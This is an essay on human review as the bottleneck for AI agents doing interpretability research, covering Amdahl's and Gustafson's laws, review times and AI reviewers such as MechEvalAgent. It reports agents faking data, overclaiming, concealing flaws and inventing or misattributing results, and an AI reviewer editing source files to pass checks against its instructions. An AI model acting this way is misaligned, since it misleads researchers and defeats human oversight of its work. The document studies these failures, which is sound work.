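# Human review as the limit on how far AI agents can speed up interpretability research

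## What interpretability agents produce and what checking it involves

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Engineers choose how a network learns, but what it learns is stored in a vast array of unlabelled numbers, set by training rather than by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces modern attempts to read such networks to the 2010s, when researchers found that early layers of image-recognition systems detect edges and deeper ones respond to more complex patterns. Much of the current work is motivated by safety, because a developer who watches only a model's outputs may miss a fault that has not yet affected them.

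Until recently, people did most interpretability research by hand. An interpretability agent is an AI system that chooses experiments, runs them and reports its conclusions. The field suits such agents because every experiment runs on a computer and an agent can test a claim about a network by changing the network. Tan argued in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that ran them. How far that is true depends on what the agents produce and what a reviewer has to do to check it.

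### Features and circuits

As a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called the layer's activity. A feature is a direction or unit in that activity that responds to a recognisable pattern. For example, *Interpreting Evo 2*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes features in Evo 2, a model of DNA trained on 9 trillion base pairs (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). Some of these features respond to stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and others respond to DNA of viral origin. Goodfire did this work with the Arc Institute, the non-profit that developed the model.

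A single neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns, so researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features, each active only rarely. The autoencoder is a small second network whose first half turns the activity of one layer into a much longer list of numbers and sets all but the largest to zero. Its second half rebuilds the original activity from the few that remain. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of Evo 2, and one entry in its list turned out to track α-helices, a common shape in folded proteins.

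A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out a particular task. The best-known example, found in the early language model GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its components are mostly attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Some early heads mark the name that occurs twice, later heads steer attention away from it, and the last group copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

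Researchers use activation patching to test whether a head does such a job. They replace a component's activity with its activity on another input and see whether the output changes. Suppose Mary gives John the drink in a second sentence. If a researcher replaces one head's activity on the first sentence with its activity on the second, and the model now favours "John", the head carries information about who is giving.

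### From question to report

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (Mark Bissell, Michael Byun and Daniel Balsam, October 2025) describes an interpretability agent called Scribe. Scribe is a language model with access to a Jupyter notebook, a document that holds code, its output and written notes. The agent writes a few lines of code, runs them, reads the resulting numbers or plot, and decides what to run next. In an early trial, the researchers gave it example code for loading a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the model Evo 2 and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. They told it to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biology, without naming a feature to look for. Scribe returned several candidates and a figure that plotted their activity along the genome. One of them, feature 2812, fired on the regions that contain ribosomal RNA (rRNA), a part of the cell's machinery for making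 proteins.

Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found the same feature and put it in their preprint on Evo 2, so anyone could check this result by comparing two figures. A new finding has no published result to compare against. Rediscovering a known result can also make an agent look more capable than it is if the answer was in its training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run any experiments, and the model listed individual heads and their roles from memory. Their agent did not rely on memory alone, though. When they mixed random noise into the experimental results, its accuracy dropped sharply once the noise made up more than 70 percent of the mixture.

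The step from hypothesis to revision is easier to follow in InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) introduced in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. A user asks in ordinary words for, say, features related to Spanish. One part of the system compares the model's activity on Spanish prompts and other prompts, then ranks features by how well they separate the two. Another part takes a candidate feature and a first guess at its meaning. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the guess is right and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them all, scores the guess on seven measures and revises it based on where it failed. It repeats this for about five rounds or until the best guess stops changing.

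For one feature in Google's Gemma-2 models, the first guess was that it responded to expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. Tests showed that the main trigger was informal French phrasing, and InterpAgent changed the label. For another feature, the tests supported interpretations as different as computer code and medical research terms about equally well, and the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning. InterpAgent logs every hypothesis, prompt, score and intervention, so a reviewer can trace a label back to the tests behind it. Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution in *Thinking in Silico* that users of the company's 2026 agent platform, Silico, can also examine all the details of an experiment.

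*Multi-shot AutoInterp* applies the same loop to features that had resisted explanation. Its agents' labels predicted feature activity 7.7 percent more accurately than labels from existing automated methods. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to respond to words that express conceptual parallelism.

### What a reviewer has to establish

An interpretability agent produces findings, each consisting of a claim about a model's internals and the evidence offered for it. Findings vary enormously in size. A feature label is a sentence that predicts which inputs the feature will fire on and which it won't, and a reviewer can test it on new examples. A circuit account assigns a role to every component and explains how the roles fit together. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six published circuits, which had between 8 and 64 components each. The agent made about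 14 tool calls per component, so an account of the largest circuit rests on about 900 calls.

Circuit accounts are also harder to get right. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits that were built so that their workings were known. The best agent put 79 percent of components into the right one of five broad categories, but no agent's written descriptions of what each component does scored above 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models' initial hypotheses usually fitted the observations. The problems arose in testing, where agents wrote incomplete test plans, ran code that crashed, and left hypotheses unresolved. When the agent ran on GPT-5.4, only 52 percent of code runs finished without an error.

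A reviewer has to establish four things about a finding of either size. The cases below come mainly from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people.

**Reviewers have to read the code itself to know whether it carries out the procedure described in the report.** One agent, trying to replicate a study of how a model predicts acronyms, reported a correlation score for the circuit but left out that its code had computed the score on only the first 20 examples. Tan mentions agents that claimed to have done ablation studies, in which a researcher disables a component to see what breaks, when their code showed they had not.

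**Checking includes testing whether a rerun reproduces the reported numbers.** In the acronym project, the reported score was 0.66, but a rerun over the full dataset gave 0.72. This gap led to the discovery of the missing examples, even though the second score was better.

**Checking that the evidence supports the conclusion** takes more than rerunning the experiment. Another agent, working on the Mary-and-John circuit, concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. A circuit that explained the behaviour would retain most of the full model's preference for the right name, but the proposed circuit retained −4.2 percent of it.

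Sometimes the gap between evidence and conclusion is much harder to see. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that, with the two stronger models they tried, a refined label outranked the agent's first guess for roughly 80 percent of features. But with four rounds of refinement, the first guess competes against four refined labels, the best from each round. If all five were equally good, a refined label would still rank first about 80 percent of the time. With the weakest model the figure was 64 percent, which is lower than equally good labels would produce. These numbers may all be correct and reproducible, but they are poor evidence that refinement helps. The French example is better evidence because one can see what the first label missed. A reviewer has to think about the design of the comparison to notice this problem, because it doesn't appear in any log file.

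**The conclusion holds beyond the cases tried.** It may fail on other inputs, on related tasks or in other models. An agent studying multilingual instructions reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron. Human reviewers found that this value came from the translation task alone, when it should have been an average over the full task. People make the same kind of mistake. Researchers had labelled one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. Whether the label is wrong or merely too simple is a matter of judgement.

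Human-written projects also failed the other checks. Bai and colleagues found that one published repository lacked the code for some of its paper's experiments, and another had a notebook that would not open.

### Why review cannot simply be dropped

Goodfire's researchers found that their agents were "biased toward optimism". A team might accept some random errors in exchange for faster work, but these errors favor one direction. The researchers describe three habits.

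One habit is shortcutting. An agent that could not download a dataset would generate artificial data and plot the trend it expected the real data to show. Another is putting a positive spin on negative results. An agent might call an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", where 1 is perfect, or build its write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked. The researchers call the third habit "eureka"-ing, or taking a bug for a breakthrough. The agent makes a coding mistake, gets 100 percent accuracy and accepts the result without question. All three habits make a report look more interesting than the work behind it, so the most striking results in unchecked reports deserve the most suspicion.

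A program has to compile and pass its tests, which check automatically that a given input produces the right output. A coding agent can run the tests, see what fails and try again until everything passes. Tests miss some faults, but they catch many before any person looks. Experiments have no equivalent, because nobody knows the right output in advance. The agent has to judge when to accept a null result, when to try another approach, and when a result is too good to be true. Goodfire's researchers thought this judgement came from experience that people build up and models still lacked. They had some success with a second agent that criticises the first one's work, and they expected many of the bad habits to fade as models improved.

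Those observations date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The best later evidence comes from outside interpretability. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 research tasks from seven scientific domains to eight agents, among them agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used an AI judge, which they had compared with human experts on 50 of the runs, to label the failures in all 800. Each of Goodfire's habits has a close counterpart in their results:

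| Goodfire's habit (2025) | Nearest failure in Fei and colleagues (2026) | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcutting | Circular validation and reliance on shortcuts | 69.0% |
| Positive spin on negative results | Overclaiming with negative results concealed | 78.1% |
| Mistaking bugs for breakthroughs | Side effects of the pipeline reported as findings | 52.4% |

In 82.5 percent of runs, the agent found a critical flaw during its own final review, wrote it down, and then reported the conclusion unchanged. But invented results seem to have become less common, appearing in 3 of 100 runs each with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 36 with the worst model in the comparison.

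A smaller study gives a more favourable picture. In the two projects that *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) follows closely, the agents began with marketable claims but gave them up in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 people surveyed had expected them to cherry-pick or p-hack (try analyses until one looks significant). The researchers also found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results. A supervising agent that had been told to double-check caught all five before the final draft. Two projects are a small sample compared with 800 runs, but they suggest that agents' optimism can change and that it matters a good deal whether the set-up requires results to be checked.

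If agents are inventing numbers less often, the errors that remain are harder for a reviewer to spot. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. A reviewer can catch an invented number by searching the logs and not finding it, but a misattributed number will appear in the logs, so the reviewer has to work out which experiment it came from.

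## The argument that review limits the speedup

Agents produce findings much faster than people can, but a person still has to check each one. If agents speed up everything except the checking, research as a whole speeds up less than the agents' part of it, and the time spent checking limits the overall speedup however fast the agents become. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

### Amdahl's law

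The law goes back to Amdahl (1967), a conference paper by Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. He argued that part of every program has to run one instruction after another, so extra processors can't speed that part up. He was responding to the many engineers who expected the next big gains to come from connecting processors to work on a problem together. His example was "data management housekeeping", which had made up about 40 percent of executed instructions for roughly ten years. He thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He therefore put the upper limit on processing speed at five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that engineers waste their effort on parallel processing unless they also speed up the sequential part by nearly as much.

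The paper had no equations, but the formula that now carries Amdahl's name is easy to derive. Call the original time for a job 1, and let r be the share of that time that nothing speeds up. The rest of the work, 1 − r, now runs s times faster, so it takes (1 − r)/s. The whole job takes r + (1 − r)/s, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

As s grows, (1 − r)/s shrinks towards zero while r stays the same, so the speedup approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. The limit is 5 if housekeeping takes a fifth of the time and 7 if it takes a seventh. If Amdahl had left the share at 40 percent, the limit would have been 2.5.

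### How the limit applies to a single finding

In interpretability research, agents speed up generation, which is all the work on a finding before anyone checks it. Review time stays the same, so r is the review share, the fraction of the original time per finding spent on review.

Suppose a researcher working by hand needed 20 hours to generate a finding. The human reviewers in the study by Bai and colleagues spent a measured average of 2.2 hours on each project. Review would then take just under 10 percent of the 22.2-hour total.

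An agent that generates findings 10 times faster cuts the 20 hours to 2. With review, the finding takes 4.2 hours instead of 22.2, so the overall speedup is 5.3 times. The table also gives the speedup for faster agents and for the case in which agent output takes twice as long to review as a person's.

| Speed of generation | Hours to generate | Overall speedup if review takes 2.2 hours | Overall speedup if review takes 4.4 hours |
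|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 2 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 100 times faster | 0.2 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Instant | 0 | 10.1 | 5.0 |

The first tenfold improvement in the agent saves 18 hours per finding, but the next saves less than two because by then review takes more than half of the total time.

The case in the right-hand column is a realistic worry. Researchers who run an experiment themselves learn along the way which steps were shaky and which plots they had to redo. When an agent runs it, they have to work this out from the logs, and the agent's report may well be too optimistic. If that doubles the review time, instant generation gives only a 5x speedup.

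The ceiling also depends heavily on the assumed 20 hours of generation time, and it is lowest for findings that were already quick to generate by hand. It equals one plus the ratio of generation time to review time, so a finding that took 5 hours to generate by hand has a ceiling of 3.3, and one that took 100 hours has a ceiling of 46.

### Findings per week and the backlog

Amdahl's formula gives the time one finding takes from start to finish. A laboratory may care more about how many findings it completes in a week, and agents can also raise that number by generating one finding while a person reviews another. Goodfire built a version of its agent that runs experiments without supervision, partly so researchers could explore several ideas at once.

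Suppose a researcher has 20 hours a week for review. At 2.2 hours each, they can review about 9 findings. Working by hand, they would generate and review only 0.9 of a finding in those 20 hours, so weekly output has risen about tenfold, which is the ceiling from the table. But reaching the ceiling this way takes a much smaller speedup in generation. An agent only 10 times faster than a person can generate 10 findings in 20 hours, which is already more than the researcher can review.

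If a researcher can review about nine findings a week and agents produce 50, the backlog of unreviewed findings grows by about 41 a week. After ten weeks it holds roughly 410, and the researcher would need about 45 more weeks to clear it even if the agents stopped.

If a team keeps the agents' output just below the 9 findings that the researcher can handle, the backlog stops growing without limit, but findings still have to wait because they arrive unevenly and some reviews take much longer than others. Goodfire's researchers, for example, often start a set of parallel follow-up experiments right after one succeeds, so results tend to come in bursts. The researcher can't save unused hours from a quiet week, so a queue forms in a busy week and clears only when the researcher has hours to spare. The closer the agents' output comes to the researcher's capacity, the fewer spare hours there are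 and the longer each queue lasts.

The simplest textbook model of a queue assumes that findings arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average. If u is the fraction of review hours in use, the average wait before review starts is the average review time multiplied by u/(1 − u). With 20 review hours a week and 2.2 hours per review, this gives:

| Findings arriving per week | Review hours in use | Average wait, in review hours |
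|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 66% | 4.3 |
| 8 | 88% | 16 |
| 8.5 | 94% | 32 |

At 8 findings a week, the average finding waits most of a working week before review begins. One more finding every two weeks doubles the wait. A team that wants quick answers therefore has to leave some reviewer time unused, which keeps its weekly output below the maximum its reviewers could handle.

### The premises

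The argument's arithmetic is hard to dispute, so disagreement is about its premises. There are five, and a critic could reject any of them.

1. *Agents speed up generation only.* They might also make review quicker by presenting their evidence well. Goodfire has its agent give each notebook a date and a descriptive label, so that a person can find and check an experiment later.
2. *Review takes human time, and the time per finding does not shrink.* Anyone who would let an AI system do some of the reviewing denies this.
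3. *Every finding needs the same review.* A label on one feature that nobody plans to use may deserve less scrutiny than a circuit account on which a developer wants to base a safety decision.
4. *An unreviewed finding adds nothing.* Researchers have always acted on hunches, and a claim that is probably right can tell them where to look next.
5. *People review findings one at a time.* A researcher could instead design a test once and run it automatically on a thousand findings.

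The size of the effect depends on which of these assumptions fails. If AI systems took over half of the work of each review, the 2.2 hours would become 1.1 and the ceiling would double to about 20. If only one finding in four needed a full review and the rest needed none, the average would fall to 0.55 hours and the ceiling would rise to about 40. If unreviewed findings had some value, the researcher would still review only 9 a week, but the other 41 would not be wasted. Automatic tests could have the largest effect, because the hours people spend would no longer have to grow with the number of findings.

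### Who says that review is the constraint

The 2.2-hour figure came from timing people as they reviewed interpretability projects. It doesn't measure whether finished work is waiting for a reviewer. People who work with agents have given testimony on that question, and there are some measurements from other fields.

Goodfire's researchers wrote in 2025 that "human verification is the main bottleneck" to scaling up experiments by agents, and coined the term "validation debt" for agent output that piles up awaiting human checks. They made the first remark in passing, while explaining why agents should keep tidy notebooks, and gave no timings. Their impression is still some evidence, because they were using these agents every day. But they also said that working with agents had so far shifted people's time towards planning, supervising and reviewing more in software development than in experiments.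 This suggests that they thought the constraint on experiments had not yet fully taken effect.

Chenhao Tan reached the same view in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* and drew the stronger conclusion that automation will not advance interpretability unless researchers can automate evaluation to some extent. He mentioned that the difficulty of reviewing agents had come up several times in the same conference session. His evidence was a set of failures. In one, an agent had to validate a circuit, but its validation code only checked whether a component was on a list, without running the model. Failures like this are a good reason to review agents' work, but they don't show how long the review takes or whether some other step, such as choosing what to study, takes longer.

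Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has itself made the comparison with Amdahl's law. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that "human code review has become a new bottleneck" at the company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. They also report a second kind of congestion, in which staff working with capable models come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

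The essay gives no figures for how long code waits for review or how many hours people spend reading it. Its one large number is an eightfold increase in merged code since 2024, and merged code has already passed whatever review Anthropic requires. By Amdahl's formula, if engineers had worked the same hours and reviewed every line as slowly as before, they could have merged eight times as much code only if review had taken up less than an eighth of their time in 2024. That is possible, but they may instead read each line faster now or leave some of the reading to software, since Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on proposed changes. Either way, a company can have a review bottleneck and still speed up a great deal.

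Some outsiders distrust the essay as a whole. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the essay appeared days after Anthropic had confidentially filed for an initial public offering. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that more AI-written code suggests a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". These doubts are mainly about how fast AI development is speeding up. A company that wanted to impress investors would have less reason to invent a bottleneck than to exaggerate the speedup, so the remark about code review is probably more reliable than the numbers around it. Interpretability findings mostly lack the automatic tests that code has, so review probably slows them more than it slows code.

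For science in general, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Most of the paper's authors are from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cautions that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

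These results support the argument less well than they first appear to, because the later stages were largely physical experiments and data collection. A biologist may wait months for a laboratory to test a hypothesis, while an interpretability agent can test its own in an afternoon, though the test then has to wait to be checked. Codreanu told Hall that a mathematical proof can be checked against formal rules, while someone has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. Interpretability lies somewhere between the two, since its experiments need no laboratory but there is no formal rule for deciding whether an explanation is right.

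The survey's questions about checking are more relevant. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that those with a net saving gained just under seven hours a week on average, a quarter of which is less than two hours. For many of these scientists, checking uses up some of the saved time but leaves most of it. This is a much smaller problem than a backlog that grows by 41 findings a week, though few of these scientists are likely to have had agents delivering finished results at anything like that rate.

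All of these are scientists' own estimates. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied behaviour instead, using more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise it. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. This fits the idea that difficult work needs more checking, but the messages don't record any checking the scientists did elsewhere, such as rerunning code or thinking about a result.

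The nearest thing to a test of the argument is a randomised trial with social scientists, reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). The company recruited researchers who had not yet taken up coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, access to Claude Code. Compared with the control group, they had started 14 percent more empirical projects after six months but had not submitted or posted more papers. This is the pattern one would expect if agents speed up the early stages of research and something later holds it back.

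This does not show that review is the bottleneck. Six months is short for a paper in the social sciences, and the extra projects may not be finished yet. Writing, co-authors or teaching could delay them as easily as checking could. Some researchers with access to Claude Code also used AI for part of the checking, which counts against the premise that agents speed up only generation. In that group, 39 percent used AI for robustness checks, in which a researcher repeats an analysis under different assumptions to see whether the result holds, compared with 28 percent of the control group.

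### Whether more generation can make up for less review

Amdahl's formula also assumes that each unit of progress will need the same mix of work as before. In the worked example, a researcher spent about nine hours generating for every hour of review. People settled on such a mix when both kinds of work took up their limited time. Once generation takes almost none of that time, it makes sense to do more of it for each hour of review.

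Extra work by agents can partly substitute for human review, so the true ceiling on the speedup is higher than 1/r. Goodfire's researchers suggest setting several agents to work on the same open question. If the agents reach the same conclusion, that is a form of replication, and a person may need less time to be convinced. If they differ, one of them may have found something useful that the others missed. A team can also generate far more findings than it could review and have people check only the most promising ones.

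How much higher depends on how good a substitute it is. Economists often describe two inputs that can stand in for each other with the Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power. Let G and R be the amounts of generation and review relative to the days before agents, and weight them by their old shares of a researcher's time:

progress = G^0.9 × R^0.1

If generation grows a hundredfold and review stays the same, progress grows 63-fold. For the same increase in agent speed, Amdahl's formula gives a 9.3-fold speedup.

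If agents produce a hundred times as many findings and people have no more hours to review them, each finding gets a hundredth of 2.2 hours, or 79 seconds. The function implies that a hundred findings with 79 seconds of review each are worth as much as 63 with a full review. That might not be absurd for feature labels, since a reviewer can try a label on a few new examples very quickly. It is very hard to believe for circuit accounts, because agents' reports often overclaim and 79 seconds is barely enough to read the summary, let alone check it against the evidence.

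Agreement between agents is also a weaker substitute for human review than it looks. Agents that run on the same model tend to share its blind spots, and if they all lean towards optimism, five copies can agree on the same mistake. When researchers run many agents in the hope that one finds something, a person still has to tell which one did, and a bug that produces a perfect score will look like the best result.

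Gustafson gave an older reply to Amdahl in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). He reported that three practical programs ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories than they would have on a single processor. The parts of these programs that had to run in sequence took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only about 110 to 200.

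Gustafson's explanation was that people who get a bigger machine rarely use it to run the same problem faster. They run a bigger problem in the same time. An engineer simulating stress in a beam, say, will divide the beam into finer pieces. The calculations for all those pieces can run side by side, so that part of the work grows with the machine, while loading the program and starting it up take about as long as before. If q is the share of time that the new machine spends on the sequential part, and it has N processors, the speedup is:

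scaled speedup = q + (1 − q) × N

This speedup grows linearly with the number of processors, with no ceiling. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. Gustafson measured the sequential share of the running time on the parallel machine, where it was 0.4 to 0.8 percent. On a single processor, the enlarged problem would take about a thousand times longer, so the same sequential work would be a tiny fraction of the total. With this smaller fraction, Amdahl's formula gives the same speedup as Gustafson's. The achievable speedup depends on whether the sequential part grows with the problem.

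Whether Gustafson's reply applies to interpretability depends on how a laboratory uses its agents. If it uses them to produce more findings, each additional finding needs 2.2 hours of review. Review time then grows in proportion to output, and the reply does not apply.

But a laboratory could use the agents to put more work into each finding. If they work 100 times faster than a person and spend 20 hours on a finding, as the researcher used to, they do work that would have taken 2,000 hours by hand. If review still takes 2.2 hours, the scaled speedup is about 90. The researcher still completes no more than 9 findings a week, but each has far more evidence behind it. For example, the agents could test much more thoroughly whether a claim holds beyond the first cases tried.

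Gustafson's reply assumes that review still takes 2.2 hours. That may hold when the extra work consists of running one test on more data, since the reviewer reads the same code whether it ran on a thousand passages of text or a million. But if the agents add new kinds of experiment, each with its own code and its own ways of going wrong, or take on larger circuits, there is more to read and review takes longer. The reply therefore works better for making simple claims more secure than for producing the ambitious accounts that people most want from interpretability.

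Neither substitution nor larger problems help much when one finding depends on another. A team might need to establish what certain features respond to before it can work out the circuit that uses them, and it might need to trust the circuit before it changes the model. If each step has to start from a checked result, producing more of something else doesn't make up for a slow check. Suppose five findings depend on each other in this way, one after the next, and the reviewer receives 8 findings a week in all. Each of the five waits about 16 review hours and then takes 2.2 hours to review, so the chain takes more than four and a half weeks. If agents work 100 times faster than a person, their work takes up one hour of that. The reviewer could review these five findings ahead of the others, but reviewing them would still take 11 hours.

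## How long review takes and how much of it AI reviewers can do

The estimate of 2.2 hours per review is an average over three kinds of project. Bai and colleagues report that a person needed 1.0 hour to check an agent's replication of a published result, 2.3 hours for an agent's answer to an open question, and 3.35 hours for a project by human researchers. The average for the agents' projects alone is about 1.65 hours, which would raise the speedup limit in the worked example from 10 to about 13. But laboratories mostly want answers to open questions, and the review time for those was close to 2.2 hours.

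Whole papers take much longer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers took days to grade agents' attempts at questions they had spent months on themselves. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work on optimisation theory and physical science for a few weeks. The agents produced 45 potential papers and 8 proposals for experimental programmes. Assuming three working days each, one person would need more than seven months to review them all. This estimate is a guess, since nobody has done the reviews yet, and Gusev and Bernal Neira think it is more likely too low than too high.

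People could spend less time on each finding if an AI reviewer did part of the work. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI reviewer for interpretability, and compared it with human reviewers.

### The MechEvalAgent study

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works from a project's plan, code, data and report. Bai and colleagues tried it on ten replications, ten open questions and ten human-written projects. In the replications, an agent had to rediscover a known mechanism, such as the circuit that completes the Mary-and-John sentences. The open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm or why it struggles to write a given number of words, had no established answer. The human-written projects came with published research.

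The AI reviewer goes through a checklist of pass-or-fail items under three headings.

**Coherence** covers whether the conclusions match the results in the notebook, whether the code carries out every step of the plan, and whether the effects are large enough to matter. It also covers whether the report justifies its main choices and gives error bars or significance tests. For agents' projects, further items cover whether the agent followed its instructions.

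**Reproducibility** covers whether the code runs and computes what it should. MechEvalAgent also redoes the experiments in a fresh session without seeing the report, and a separate agent compares the new results with the old ones. The numbers must match within 5 percent.

**Generalizability** requires the finding to hold for at least one example in a new model and at least one new input. If the project proposes a new method, the method also has to work on a similar task. One example is a weak test, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not guarantee that the result transfers to other models.

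MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times, and an item passed only if it did so in all three runs. Three human experts separately reviewed the projects using the same checklists and instructions, with one expert per project. The experts also had to reproduce the results and test whether those results generalised.

| Kind of project | Human review time | AI review time | Agreement on checklist items |
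|---|---|---|---|
| Replication by an agent | 1.0 hour | Under 30 minutes | 86.4% |
| Open question answered by an agent | 2.3 hours | Under 30 minutes | 80.5% |
| Project by human researchers | 3.35 hours | About 1 hour | 80.5% |

The human experts found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and missed the other 20, but it also found 51 issues that the experts had missed.

Most of the extra issues MechEvalAgent found concerned reproducibility and generalizability, which take people the longest to check. In the acronym project, all three of its runs found the gap between the reported score and the rerun score, while the human reviewer reported no problem. In a project on how a model recognises unanswerable questions, MechEvalAgent found that disabling the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit is important.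 The human reviewer had written only that the justification was insufficient.

The issues that only people found, such as the neuron whose support value came from the translation task alone, involved interpretation and scope.

When MechEvalAgent could not run code, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45 percent on average. Bai and colleagues tested this with one version that saw only the final report and another that could read the code but not run it. Both versions tended to mark items the experts had passed as failures, so a team relying on them would have spent much of its time on false alarms.

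### How much weight the study can bear

Agreement above 80 percent is weak evidence that an AI reviewer works well, because most items pass. The checklists have about 20 items per project, or roughly 600 across the 30 projects. If each of the 87 issues the experts found was one failed item, the experts passed about 85 percent of the items. A reviewer that passed every item would then have agreed with them on the same share. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 issues, or 77 percent. This catch rate is more informative, because a reviewer that passed every item would have caught none.

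The 51 extra issues also vary in importance. Agents often copy a block of code to run it on new inputs instead of writing a reusable function. This doesn't affect whether a circuit is real, but MechEvalAgent failed projects for it and the experts did not, so they disagreed on the redundancy item in 60 to 70 percent of projects, or about 20. Copied code could therefore account for a large part of the 51 issues.

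The two lists can be used to estimate roughly how many issues both sides missed. The experts found 67 of the 118 issues on MechEvalAgent's list, or 57 percent. If the 87 issues they found overall were also 57 percent of the total, there would be about 153 issues, 15 of them on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way from two rounds of trapping. The true number is probably higher, because some issues are likely to be hard for both people and AI reviewers to find.

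The three experts were authors of the study. They also scored MechEvalAgent's assessments, giving them more than 4.7 out of 5 on average, so the evidence that the extra issues it found are real comes from the people who built it. Each project had only one expert, so there is no way to tell how often two experts would have disagreed.

More worryingly, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files in early runs to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files and used version control to watch for changes. They also noticed that Claude Code tended to avoid giving negative feedback and exploited ambiguities in the checklist to pass items. The reviewer therefore had some of the same optimistic bias that makes agents' research hard to trust.

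Requiring three passes compensates for this leniency, but it probably also fails many items that an expert would pass. When Bai and colleagues let the majority of runs decide instead, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4 percent.

### Other tests of AI reviewers

Goodfire has used critic agents in three ways. One critic reviews a finished experiment and lists errors and limitations. Another monitors a running experiment and intervenes when the agent tries a shortcut. The third answers a researcher's questions about a session in progress, and it can run on a different model from the agent's. In one case, GPT-5 spotted an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire doesn't report how many errors the critics catch or how many false alarms they raise.

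In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that its automated Claude reviewer could have stopped about a third of the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had passed the checks Anthropic used at the time, so catching a third would have been an improvement. But the company does not report how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged, and people have to look into every flag. It also says its engineers wrote the faulty code, whereas Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code and may be worse at spotting the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

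*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, from scientific peer review. Forty-five scientists rated whether 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, significant and well supported. On a score combining the three, GPT-5.2 reached 60.0 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant. They also tended to lose track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files. This would be a problem in interpretability, where the evidence for one large circuit can be spread over hundreds of tool calls.

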